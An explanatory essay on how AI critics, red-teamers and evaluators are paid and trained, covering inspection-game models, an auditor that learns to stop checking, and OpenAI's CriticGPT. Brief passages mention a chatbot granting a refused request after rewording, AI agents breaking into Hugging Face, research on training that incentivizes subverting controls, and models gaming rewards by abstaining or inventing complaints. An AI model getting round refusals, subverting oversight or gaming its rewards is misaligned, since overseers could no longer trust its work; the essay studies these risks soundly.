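# Incentives and independence of AI critics and red-teamers

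## Who criticises AI systems, and what would make a critic independent?

Companies that build AI systems look for flaws in them before and after release, and so do some people outside those companies. Here, a critic is a person or model whose task is to find and report flaws in an AI system or its outputs. A flaw may appear in a single answer, such as an invented court case in a legal memo. It may also appear only over repeated attempts, as when a chatbot declines a dangerous request four times and then grants it on the fifth rewording.

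The deployer is the company that puts the system into use. It is often also the developer, and it usually hires, trains or invites the critic. The company with the most to lose from a bad report therefore tends to choose who writes it. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), the company controls the terms even when the critic comes from outside, and the whole practice relies on the goodwill of a few large firms.

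A red-teamer is a critic who looks for flaws by trying to make the system fail or cause harm. The name comes from American military war games, in which a "blue team" played against an enemy "red team". Computer security specialists then borrowed it for people who attack a network to test its defences. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes that AI testers may receive a list of things the model should not do and then try one prompt after another to make it do them. This can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there is none. CSET notes that people nevertheless often treat the mere fact of red-teaming as an assurance of safety.

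### The kinds of critic

AI companies do much of the testing of their models themselves. When a company releases a new model, it often publishes a "system card", a report that includes test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to whoever had carried them out, and found that 68% were internal. That figure covers only the evaluations companies chose to cite, so it is a rough guide to who does the testing overall. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

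Deployers also hire contractors, from hourly workers who attack or rate a model to specialists who work for a few days. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of experts who tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that answers any request, harmful or not, and scored how much it would help a novice. These experts are critics too, although OpenAI does not call their work red-teaming, a term it keeps for stress tests of particular safeguards.

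Anyone may look for flaws as a bounty hunter. The company publishes rules on what counts as a flaw and pays a bounty for each report it accepts.

An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that tests a deployer's systems or safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives one estimate of a few dozen such organisations worldwide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says they can confirm a company's own findings, add methods independent of the company's, and supply expertise it lacks. Some outside evaluators review a company's tests without running any themselves. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain, it ran its own experiments on how dangerous a malicious user could make them, because few outsiders have the necessary equipment. It then asked outsiders to criticise its methods and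 results. Embedded assessors, a newer kind of outside evaluator, work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares their access to that of an employee doing similar work. OpenAI named its first four in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026.

AI models also criticise AI systems. Some red-teaming software uses one AI system to attack another. More often, the software uses a model to grade the answers an attack produces. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly. Over half of those 18 used AI graders, and none explicitly provided for human grading. Developers also train models specifically to write criticism, often using human ratings of that criticism as the training signal.

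Every criticism needs a judge, the person or model that decides whether it is right. For a bounty, the judge is typically a member of the company's staff. For a model in training, it may be a paid rater or a second model. An AI grader in a red-teaming tool is both critic and judge, since its verdict can be added to the total without anyone checking it.

### What the reports are for

Developers use critics' reports in training. If a critic flags a bad answer, the developer can correct it or mark it down before the next round of training, and the model becomes less likely to produce similar answers. The critic's errors also affect the model, because training treats flawed answers the critic passed as examples to imitate and good answers it wrongly condemned as examples to avoid.

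Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that AI systems routinely go through testing, fixes and more testing before the developer decides whether to release them. A bad enough finding can lead the company to add safeguards or postpone the release.

The third audience is the public, which reads system cards and the evaluators' own reports. Investors read them too. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which maps who produces test results and who acts on them, includes test scores and incident history in what funders base their decisions on. A published flaw can therefore cost the deployer money even if it never harms a user, so the deployer has a reason to care about a report's wording as well as its truth.

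### Misses, false alarms and skew

A critic can miss a real flaw, or raise a false alarm by reporting a flaw that is not real. Suppose a chatbot has given 100 answers, and a very careful check has identified the 10 that are flawed. Two critics who know nothing of that check read all 100. One is lenient and reports a flaw only when certain, while the other is overzealous and objects to anything that looks odd.

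| | Lenient critic | Overzealous critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers flagged | 5 | 39 |
| Real flaws reported | 4 | 9 |
| Misses | 6 | 1 |
| False alarms | 1 | 30 |
| Sound answers passed | 89 | 60 |

Four of the lenient critic's five reports are correct, but it misses six of the ten flaws. The overzealous critic misses only one, but makes 30 baseless complaints that somebody has to read and dismiss. The number of correct verdicts is not enough to decide which critic is better, because someone who passed all 100 answers without reading them would get 90 right, compared with 93 for the lenient critic and 69 for the overzealous one.

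Both of these critics have a skew, meaning a systematic lean in what a critic looks for or reports. Random error has no such pattern. For example, a third reader who is tired, but neither lenient nor harsh, might miss three flaws and raise three false alarms at random. Six verdicts are wrong, yet the reader reports ten flaws, which happens to be the true number. A second tired reader would make different mistakes and catch most of what the first one missed, but a second lenient critic would probably pass the same six bad answers as the first.

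The total number of flaws a critic reports can also look normal when the selection is severely skewed. A critic who finds every flaw in computer code and overlooks every flaw in medical advice may report about as many flaws as anyone else. So may a red team that attacks only where its client told it to.

In practice, nobody has a complete list of the errors a critic should find. False alarms still come to light because a judge reviews each report and rejects some, but most missed errors go unnoticed because few people recheck the answers the critic passed. A lenient critic can therefore keep a good reputation for a long time.

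### What can act as an incentive

An incentive is anything that changes what a critic looks for, reports or leaves out. The most obvious is money, whether a salary, a fee or a bounty. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in cash or free use of its models, though some decline it. It says that payment never depends on the result. That rule removes the crudest incentive, a fee for a favourable report, but an assessor who accepts the money may still want to be hired again.

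The hope of further work can be strong when assessors have few potential customers. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls the charitable funding available so far unpredictable and insufficient. That leaves the AI companies as an obvious source of income.

Access to AI companies' models and products can influence a critic, as payment can. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models are capable of, says it takes no payment from AI companies, but it gets to study unreleased models and use the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it conceded that this arrangement "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Friendship may also matter. METR disclosed that some of the staff on the project in question had close personal relationships with people at AI companies.

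Legal risk affects both critics and deployers. Outside assessors at OpenAI sign non-disclosure agreements and may face a claim for breach of contract if they publish too much, while employees risk losing their jobs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points to three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information improperly while working with outsiders, and sees a possible chilling effect whether or not the dismissals were justified. CSET suggests that liability for harm would give deployers a reason to test more thoroughly. Liability could also lead them to prefer that flaws go unrecorded.

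Instructions are also an incentive, though a less obvious one. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. A bank worried about burglars would give the team lockpicks and rope, while one worried about a smooth talker persuading a clerk to open the door would give it personnel files. Each choice makes some discoveries likely and others nearly impossible, however honest the team is.

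The last item, the training reward, applies only to models. During training, a model writes several criticisms of the same answer, and a person or a program gives each one a score, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that criticisms like the high-scoring ones become more probable. Researchers say that training "incentivises" a behaviour, a word that misleads people who are new to this usage. Applied to a model, "incentive" means that training or a prompt makes some behaviour more likely, not that the model wants anything. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for instance, sets out to examine "whether training incentivizes subversion", that is, whether training makes a model more likely to undermine the controls on it. A prompt such as "be strict" is an incentive in the same sense, because it changes which words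 are likely to come next, but it does so without changing the model itself.

### Three senses of "independent"

When a company announces an independent review, the word can refer to at least three different things.

A critic has independence of interest if its only stake in its findings is whether they are right. It has independence of error if its mistakes are not correlated with those of the system it checks or those of other critics. It has independence of scope and publication if it, rather than the deployer, decides what to examine and what to publish. A critic can have any one of these without the others.

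A university researcher who accepts no industry money might check ten thousand chatbot answers for factual errors. That is too many for anyone to read, so the researcher has a second model grade them. If both models learned the same falsehood from similar training text, the grader will mark it correct every time it appears, and the researcher's financial independence will not prevent this. CSET warns in general terms that an AI evaluator may not catch another AI's mistake, but does not measure how often this happens.

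Something close to this has already happened. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. This is evidence that the investigation relied on fallible models, but not that the investigators' agents went wrong in the same places as the systems under investigation, as they would have to for their errors not to be independent.

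Colleagues who trained together and read the same papers may well overlook the same things, whoever pays them. METR works out of a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under review.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI lets evaluators publish without its approval if they ran their tests independently on the released version of a model. This freedom applies to paid evaluators as well as unpaid ones. Evaluators have much less freedom to publish work done on a model before its release, because the company reviews that work first and may redact it.

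A company can still limit what critics publish when they decline its fee. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI's review of METR's post on the gpt-oss models did not change its conclusions, but that METR removed one comparison with an earlier draft of an OpenAI paper because OpenAI regards such drafts as confidential. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. However, OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and may have non-public information removed. Transluce also may not publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI.

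In early summer 2025, two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, ran their in-house tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side, where its own researchers chose what to test. Tests built at another company may well catch errors that the developer's own tests would miss. But Anthropic sells competing products, so it had something to gain from a harsh verdict on OpenAI. It also had a reason to be gentle, because it knew OpenAI was testing its models at the same time.

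## How must a critic be rewarded to report real flaws and only those?

The fewer flaws a system has, the less a critic can earn by looking for them. Economists know this problem from inspection games, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Melvin Dresher analysed an early one for the RAND Corporation in 1962, with arms control inspectors in mind. In 1968 Gary Becker argued that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the risk and severity of punishment. An inspector makes a similar calculation, since checking takes effort and may turn up nothing.

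*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to two AI models in training. A solver writes answers, and an auditor, the critic in this game, decides which ones to send to a judge for a proper check.

### The auditor's margin

The auditor gains r_catch when it challenges a flawed answer and loses r_fp (for "false positive") when it challenges a sound one. It also loses r_audit on every challenge, to account for the work involved. If it doesn't challenge an answer, its reward is zero.

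Let p_align be the share of answers that are sound. A challenge then hits a flawed answer with probability 1 − p_align, and its average return is

(1 − p_align) × r_catch − p_align × r_fp − r_audit,

which rearranges to

r_catch − r_audit − p_align(r_catch + r_fp).

This is the auditor's margin. Auditing pays when it is above zero, and training then makes it more frequent.

If r_catch = 1, r_fp = 0.5 and r_audit = 0.1, the margin is 0.9 − 1.5 × p_align, so auditing has a positive expected reward only while fewer than 60% of answers are sound. If the auditor challenges 100 answers of which 50 are sound, it gains 50 for the catches, loses 25 for the false alarms and 10 for auditing, and comes out 15 ahead. If the solver improves until 95 of the 100 are sound, the auditor gains 5 and loses 57.5. It would then do better to challenge nothing, and training will push it toward doing so.

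That is why even a diligent, honest critic stops looking once a system seems reliable. The five flawed answers in that batch are as bad as before, but nobody has a reason to look for them.

A larger reward for each catch can get the auditor to resume auditing, but the increase must be large. r_catch must exceed 11.5 when 95% of the work is sound, and 59.5 when 99% is sound.

Rewards of that size can encourage false challenges if the judge makes mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues also analyze a version with an unreliable judge, in which the auditor's reward depends on the verdict rather than the truth. Suppose r_catch is 11.5, the other two numbers are unchanged, and the solver's answers are all sound. If the judge wrongly rejects more than 5% of the answers it sees, the auditor gains by challenging everything, because it collects the large reward for each of the judge's errors.

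### If the critic can look first

The 60% figure depends on the basic formula's assumption that auditing an answer and objecting to it are the same act, so the auditor is penalized for a false alarm every time it audits a sound answer. Most critics, however, read an answer before deciding whether to object.

Let r_audit be what the reader loses by reading an answer, and suppose a careful reader always sees whether the answer is flawed. This reader raises no false alarms, so the return on reading is (1 − p_align) × r_catch − r_audit. With the same three numbers, the return is positive as long as fewer than 90% of answers are sound. At 95%, the catch reward has to exceed 2, instead of 11.5. A more realistic reader, who notices 80% of the flaws and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound answers, would need a catch reward of about 3.1, also at 95%.

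This is a large improvement, but the required reward still grows without limit as flaws become rarer, because it has to compensate the reader for more fruitless reading per flaw found.

Looking first also leaves the critic free to skip the looking and object to everything. That saves the cost of reading and incurs a false alarm on each sound answer. A perfect reader will therefore do the work only if two conditions hold:

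- r_catch is greater than r_audit ÷ (1 − p_align). Otherwise passing everything unread is the better choice.
- r_fp is greater than r_audit ÷ p_align. Otherwise flagging everything unread is the better choice.

For a system that is 95% sound, the thresholds are 2 for the catch reward and about 0.105 for the false-alarm penalty. When a system is mostly reliable, then, a small penalty is enough to discourage blind complaint, but discouraging silence takes a large reward. A deployer who raises the penalty mainly out of annoyance at false alarms is addressing the easier problem. If the reader is imperfect, the higher penalty also makes silence harder to discourage, since even a careful critic will sometimes incur it.

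### Harsher penalties, fewer checks

So far the share of sound answers has been fixed. In the full game it depends on the auditor, because what happens to the solver's answers affects its training.

The solver receives a reward r_A if the judge upholds its answer or never sees it, and a lower reward r_M if the judge condemns it. Agarwal and colleagues add a pull towards flawed answers, which they write as Ω. They have in mind that training on human ratings can favour an answer that sounds convincing over an honest admission of uncertainty. If the auditor challenges a share p_audit of all answers, a sound answer pays when

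p_audit × (r_A − r_M) > Ω.

With a penalty gap r_A − r_M of 1 and a pull of 0.2, the auditor has to challenge more than 20% of answers to keep the solver honest.

The two models cannot settle into any fixed habit. If every answer is sound, the auditor does better to stop auditing. Once it stops, the solver does better to give in to the pull. Flawed answers then make auditing worthwhile again, and the auditing makes the solver careful again. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies that neither side can improve on alone, is a mixed one, in which each side acts at random at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

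p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) ÷ (r_catch + r_fp)

p_audit = Ω ÷ (r_A − r_M)

In the running example, 60% of answers are sound and the auditor challenges 20% of them. Doubling the penalty gap to 2, so that the solver loses twice as much when the judge condemns its answer, halves the auditing rate to 10% but leaves the share of sound answers at 60%.

The solver's penalty does not appear in the formula for p_align. With a harsher penalty, less auditing is enough to keep the solver's behavior the same, so the auditor audits less. George Tsebelis described this "paradox of penalties" for crime and policing in 1989. Getting more sound answers in equilibrium requires changing the auditor's rewards. For instance, raising r_catch to 11.5 brings the share of sound answers to 95%.

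People do not behave quite as the equilibrium of an inspection game predicts. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, had 196 people play such a game for real money. Half of them could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect a possible thief. A theft earned 5 points, and the punishment was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. In equilibrium, the harsher punishment would cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave theft at 50%. In the experiment, inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell too. The statistical analysis suggests that theft responded more strongly than inspection did. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people's strategic reasoning is too limited for them to play the equilibrium.

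It is an open question whether a trained model would behave as the equilibrium predicts or as the people in Leipzig did. Agarwal and colleagues warn that training does not in general lead to the mixed equilibrium, and that models learning against each other can cycle instead. The formula is better evidence of which way each reward pushes behaviour than of where two particular models will end up. In the laboratory, harsher penalties for the offender did reduce checking, consistent with the first half of the paradox.

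### What economists learned about paying inspectors

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, distinguished punishing enforcers for corruption or slack work from rewarding them for success, and preferred rewards. In one form of their proposal, a private enforcer would keep the offender's fine after a successful case and reimburse the defendant's legal expenses after an unsuccessful one, which in effect rewards catches and penalizes false alarms.

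Their main worry was bribery. An offender facing a large fine can offer the inspector part of it to keep quiet, and an inspector on a flat salary has only a moral reason to refuse. An inspector who receives the fine himself has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. Polinsky and Shavell (2001) extend the analysis of corruption to extortion and framing, where the enforcer threatens or accuses someone who has done nothing. Paying for convictions does not deter these abuses and may well encourage them.

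The false-alarm penalty is hard to set for police too. In the model in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, stronger penalties for wrongful arrest reduce the number of innocent people in custody but increase crime. Weak penalties also increase crime, because they lead officers to investigate badly, and bad investigation doesn't deter people from committing crimes.

In *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, Andreozzi (2004) finds that a stronger incentive to enforce the law makes offences more frequent when inspectors choose their policy first and the people they inspect can see it. The solver and auditor example shows how something like this might happen. The solver gives flawed answers unless the auditor challenges more than 20% of answers. If the auditor commits to challenging 21%, every answer is sound and it loses 0.6 per challenge. At 19%, every answer is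 flawed and it gains 0.9 per challenge, so an auditor with no other stake in the answers will choose 19%. An inspector who is also harmed by the offences has some reason to prevent them, but that reason becomes relatively weaker as the reward for each catch grows.

Money alone may not overcome this. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, which also models an authority that rewards an agent for monitoring, finds that the authority cannot get the agent to monitor intensively even with unlimited funds. In the model, rewards of this kind cannot reduce crime below a certain level.

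Committing to a policy in advance can deter violations when the inspector wants there to be none. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who is trying to stop the diversion of nuclear material and who loses whatever the violator gains. If that inspector can commit to a random schedule of visits, the other side obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. A critic paid per flaw has a different incentive, because they earn nothing if there are no flaws to find.

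### Paying for vigilance

One solution is to pay critics for finding nothing when there was nothing to find. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, model this for a market in AI auditing where a government requires every AI company to hire a private auditor. Each auditor chooses whether to invest in good tools and staff. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely.

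A good auditor spends 1 unit more than a poor one and detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a poor one detects nothing. The government can offer 1.2 units for each unsafe company an auditor catches, or it can pay 1.2 units to every auditor and take the money back from any that lets an unsafe company through. Bova and colleagues call the second scheme "Vigilant Incentives". They call the first "Bounty Incentives" in the preprint and "Adversarial Incentives" in the journal version, Bova (2024).

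Putting those numbers into their formulas gives an auditor the following profits.

| What the companies do | Pay per catch: good auditor | Pay per catch: poor auditor | Vigilant pay: good auditor | Vigilant pay: poor auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never develop safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Develop safely only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

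The last row matters most because companies tend to adjust their behavior when they can see how closely they are watched. Under pay per catch, a good auditor deters companies from misbehaving, so it finds nothing and loses its investment. A poor auditor also finds nothing, but it has spent nothing. Auditors therefore don't invest in getting better, and companies stay unsafe. Under vigilant pay, only the good auditor keeps its fee, which need only be larger than the extra cost of being good.

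The top row shows when auditors can become complacent again. If the companies have become safe whoever audits them, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one 0.2. In the simulations, auditors sometimes let their standards slip at this point, and unsafe companies then return. The middle row shows that a payment of this size also fails to make good auditing worthwhile against companies that ignore auditors altogether.

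The scheme also has a practical weakness, because the government can take money back only if someone discovers what the auditors missed. The model assumes that someone does, but Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would need a strong monitoring capacity of its own. Their simulations have 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, and they report that the benefits weaken with around 10 companies. The number of companies building the most capable systems is much closer to 10 than to 50.

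When critics review individual answers, their misses can be found with less effort. Agarwal and colleagues propose that the judge see every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of those it passes. The sample is drawn after the auditor has decided, and neither the auditor nor the solver learns of the draw in advance. The auditor then can't hide the solver's errors by never flagging anything, and each miss the judge finds can count against it.

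In the earlier example, 95% of answers are sound, the critic earns 1 unit for catching a flaw, and reading an answer takes effort worth 0.1 units, so reading loses the critic an average of 0.05 units per answer. If the judge rechecks one in ten of the answers that the critic passes, reading becomes the better choice once the penalty for an exposed miss exceeds 10 units. If the judge rechecks half of them, the penalty need only exceed 2 units, but the deployer must pay for much more judging. The judge must also be better than the critic at spotting the flaws in question, or the recheck will confirm the miss.

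Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2012 model by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer keeps a monitor honest by occasionally arranging a violation. In the AI case, the deployer would add known bad answers to those the critic reviews. If that raised the flawed share from 5% to 15%, the original reward for catching a flaw would again make reading worthwhile, although the critic might learn to spot the planted flaws and neglect the natural ones.

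### An experiment with changing rewards

Agarwal and colleagues tried a different remedy, repeatedly changing the rewards during training. Both of their models started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model. The solver received a programming problem and either wrote a program or abstained. The auditor read the program and either abstained or wrote one test meant to fail if the program had a bug. The researchers ran the programs against reference tests to determine which model was right.

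They prepared eight reward profiles. The default gave the auditor 1 for a catch and subtracted 1 for a false alarm. Another raised the catch reward to 1.7 and lowered the penalty to 0.55 to encourage flagging, and a third did roughly the reverse. Other profiles changed the solver's rewards for abstaining or for getting a bug past the auditor. Training ran for 80 rounds. After each round, a controller scored the pair on separate problems and used the scores so far to choose the next profile, favouring those that had done well but still trying the rest.

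The scores measured how much the designers valued each outcome, and were separate from the rewards that either model received in training. A correct program that the auditor did not flag scored 1, a bug that it caught 0.5, an abstention by the solver 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed bug −1.

Before training, the solver attempted an answer and got it wrong in 61.9% of samples. After training with changing rewards, this fell to 28.6%. The rate barely changed in three other training runs, ending at 59.8% with the default profile throughout, 60.8% with simple right-or-wrong rewards for both models, and 62.2% with the solver training alone.

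The run with the default profile is the most instructive for designing a critic. Midway through training, its auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a direct case of their theory, in which the auditor loses its incentive to look for bugs as correct programs become common. The numbers don't fit that account very well. On problems outside its training set, the solver was still wrong in about 60% of samples at the end of the run, and the simple margin with these rewards would have favoured auditing. The solver may have done better on the problems it trained on, but the rewards suggest a simpler explanation. The auditor lost 2 points for an unusable test, 0.15 for a test that missed the bug, and 1 for a test that failed correct code. It lost nothing by abstaining, and earned 0.05 if the program was right. Abstaining was therefore the safe choice for a small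 model that found good tests hard to write, however common bugs were.

The solver in the successful run also abstained much more than the others, which accounts for a good part of its result, since a model can always avoid wrong answers by not answering. In a side experiment, a solver training alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining declined 97.5% of the problems. It was wrong in only 1.0% of samples, but right in only 1.5%. The solver in the successful run, by contrast, had learned something about which problems it couldn't solve. When the experimenters forced it to attempt every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems.

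On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, the solver answered 56.75% of the 400 tasks incorrectly, compared with 84% for the run with right-or-wrong rewards. But it abstained so often that it also solved fewer tasks than that run. By the designers' scoring, it did worse than the right-or-wrong run, the solver that trained alone, and the original model with no extra training.

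Even the favourable numbers warrant caution. Each method was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. Programming is also unusually easy to check, because a computer can run tests to settle whether code works. The results may not carry over to medical advice or legal memos, which a computer can't test this way.

It is also unclear whether choosing the profiles well contributed much to the result. The controller used each of the eight profiles 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. The main comparisons were all with fixed rewards, so they don't test whether picking profiles at random would have worked equally well.

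The auditor also improved little after the early rounds. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers from eight stages of training with auditors from the same eight stages. The average score rose from 0.049 with the earliest solver to 0.242 with the last. Across auditors, it rose from 0.043 with the earliest to 0.197 with one from about a quarter of the way through training, then fell to 0.173 with the last. The experiment is decent evidence that varied rewards can keep a critic from falling silent while the solver learns caution, but much weaker evidence that they produce a better critic.

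### More than one critic

An obvious response to an unreliable critic is to add another. Agarwal and colleagues briefly discuss this for a system in which an answer goes to the judge once a certain number of critics have flagged it. They expect additional critics to increase coverage but also to cause free-riding, unnecessary referrals and cascades of false alarms. Although they offer no calculations, small examples show how serious free-riding and cascades could be.

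When critics who report the same flaw share a reward, adding critics can leave more answers unread. Suppose 15% of answers are flawed, reading one costs 0.1, the shared reward is 1, and critics correctly judge every answer they read. A critic working alone gains an average of 0.05 per answer and reads them all. If two critics both read everything, each gets half of the reward and loses an average of 0.025 per answer, so each would do better to skip the answers the other reads. When neither knows what the other will do, the equilibrium is for each to read two-thirds of the answers, which leaves one in nine unread. With three critics almost a quarter go unread, and with a very large number, about 42%.

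The critics could avoid this by dividing up the answers in advance. The deployer could also pay each critic in full for a flaw, even if others report it too, and accept paying several times for the same discovery. Requiring two critics to flag an answer before the judge reviews it creates a different problem. A critic earns nothing for reading an answer that the other skips, so neither will read if each expects the other not to.

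Cascades arise when critics can see each other's verdicts. Suppose 40% of answers are flawed, each critic's reading is right 80% of the time, and a critic gains 1 point for flagging a flawed answer and loses 0.5 for flagging a sound one. The first critic misreads a sound answer and flags it. The second reads it correctly, but the two readings are equally reliable and cancel out, so the second critic is back to a 40% chance that the answer is flawed. At those odds a flag earns 0.1 points on average, so the second critic flags the answer against its own reading. Every later critic flags it too, so ten critics may all flag a sound answer because the first one misread it.

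Agarwal and colleagues suggest rewarding informative complaints, meaning those that help produce a correct verdict, and penalising needless ones. They admit that deciding which complaints are informative may be harder than the original problem. Having the critics commit to their verdicts before seeing anyone else's would stop the cascade, though it would not help if they all misread the answer in the same way.

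## What do model critics learn from the rewards used to train them?

Few tasks come with ready-made tests like those in the coding experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Without such tests, a developer training a critic usually has to base the reward on somebody's opinion of the critique.

### Training a critic on approval

OpenAI's CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, usually computer code, and attaches comments to the passages it identifies as flawed. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid contractors compare answers and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) argued that even experienced contractors would soon be unable to spot the mistakes in ChatGPT's answers, so OpenAI built CriticGPT to help them.

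Contractors first took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing model critic on the altered code three times. If it found the bug every time, they were supposed to insert one that was harder to find.

Each contractor then compared four critiques of the sabotaged code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a problem that did not exist. Finally, they scored each critique against the other three. OpenAI told the contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, thorough and concise.

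OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts how highly contractors would rate a critique. It then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques with higher predicted ratings. Finding a real bug therefore increased the reward only to the extent that it raised the predicted rating.

Planting bugs made the contractors' opinions better informed. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to look for, and agreed more when they had one. Critics that OpenAI trained only on code without planted bugs did far worse in automated tests. Planting bugs also avoids long runs of sound answers, which give an auditor little reward for checking.

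But training on planted bugs skewed the critic towards the kinds of bugs people think of planting. McAleese and colleagues report that reinforcement learning taught it to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted ones. On mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, the trained critic could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT told to write a critique. They attribute this partly to the trained critic's greater caution, since it made fewer complaints but a larger share of them were right, and partly to OpenAI having used less computing power to train it than to train ChatGPT.

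### One number for misses and false alarms

To make the critic more thorough again, OpenAI added a search. The model generates 28 candidate critiques and a program keeps the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of passages criticised.

The chosen critique objects to about two passages on average at the lowest of the four settings OpenAI tried, and about five at the highest. Most of the published results use a setting that gives four. A critique with more objections is more likely to include both the real bug and an invented one.

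Whoever runs the critic can change the modifier without retraining. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance of misses and false alarms is best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would mean repeating the whole training process at each setting. The deployer therefore decides how lenient its own critic is, with no agreed standard to follow. A company using such a critic to count its product's flaws could cut the count by more than half by changing the modifier. It could defend the choice honestly, because the remaining complaints would be more accurate.

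### What contractors preferred

For bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to ChatGPT's in 62.7% of comparisons and to a paid human reviewer's in 62.8%. For planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to the humans' more than 80% of the time, and both models caught many more bugs than the human reviewers did.

Those reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they spent around fifty minutes on each review. They wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the software library in question. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the models, but these reviewers were the contractors OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

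The models also nitpicked and invented problems much more often than the humans did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues call its rate "still quite high". In one published sample, at least one of its comments on a short encryption program describes a bug that isn't there.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone and contained fewer invented problems than the model's unedited critiques. At a given rate of spurious complaints, they were also more thorough than the model's critiques at any search setting.

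Yet in direct comparisons on ChatGPT's own bugs, contractors preferred a team's critique to a lone human's 60.4% of the time, no more often than they preferred the model's critique to a lone human's. Removing invented complaints brought no measurable gain in approval. The teams' critiques may have been worse in some other way that offset the gain, but it may also be that readers often fail to notice when a complaint is invented. If so, training a critic on their approval would do little to discourage invented complaints.

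Two other tests come closer to measuring whether the critiques are useful. OpenAI ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", then had people reread the answers it flagged, along with its critiques. In 24% of those cases, they said the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor reread "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The critic was probably picking out the doubtful answers, though some readers may also have lowered their ratings because they were swayed by a confident critique.

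In the other test, which had a known right answer, contractors had 20 minutes to tell which of two programs written for a difficult programming contest worked and which failed. The critiques did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic could not find the bugs either, since OpenAI had needed many attempts to produce a working program.

### Flaws a model can detect but does not name

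A critic can also miss a flaw that the same model would have detected in a different role. Saunders and colleagues, who trained earlier critics at OpenAI in 2022, proposed a way to measure this. One copy of a model, the discriminator, outputs only the probability that an answer is good, while another, the critic, has to name what is wrong with it. If the discriminator rejects bad answers that the critic cannot fault, they call the difference the discriminator–critique gap. Their measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques.

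A network can pick up statistical signs of a bad answer without being able to explain them, so the gap doesn't show that a model is hiding anything. But a reward for approval does nothing to close the gap, because raters will see a correct criticism that the critic can't support as a vague complaint and give it a low rating.

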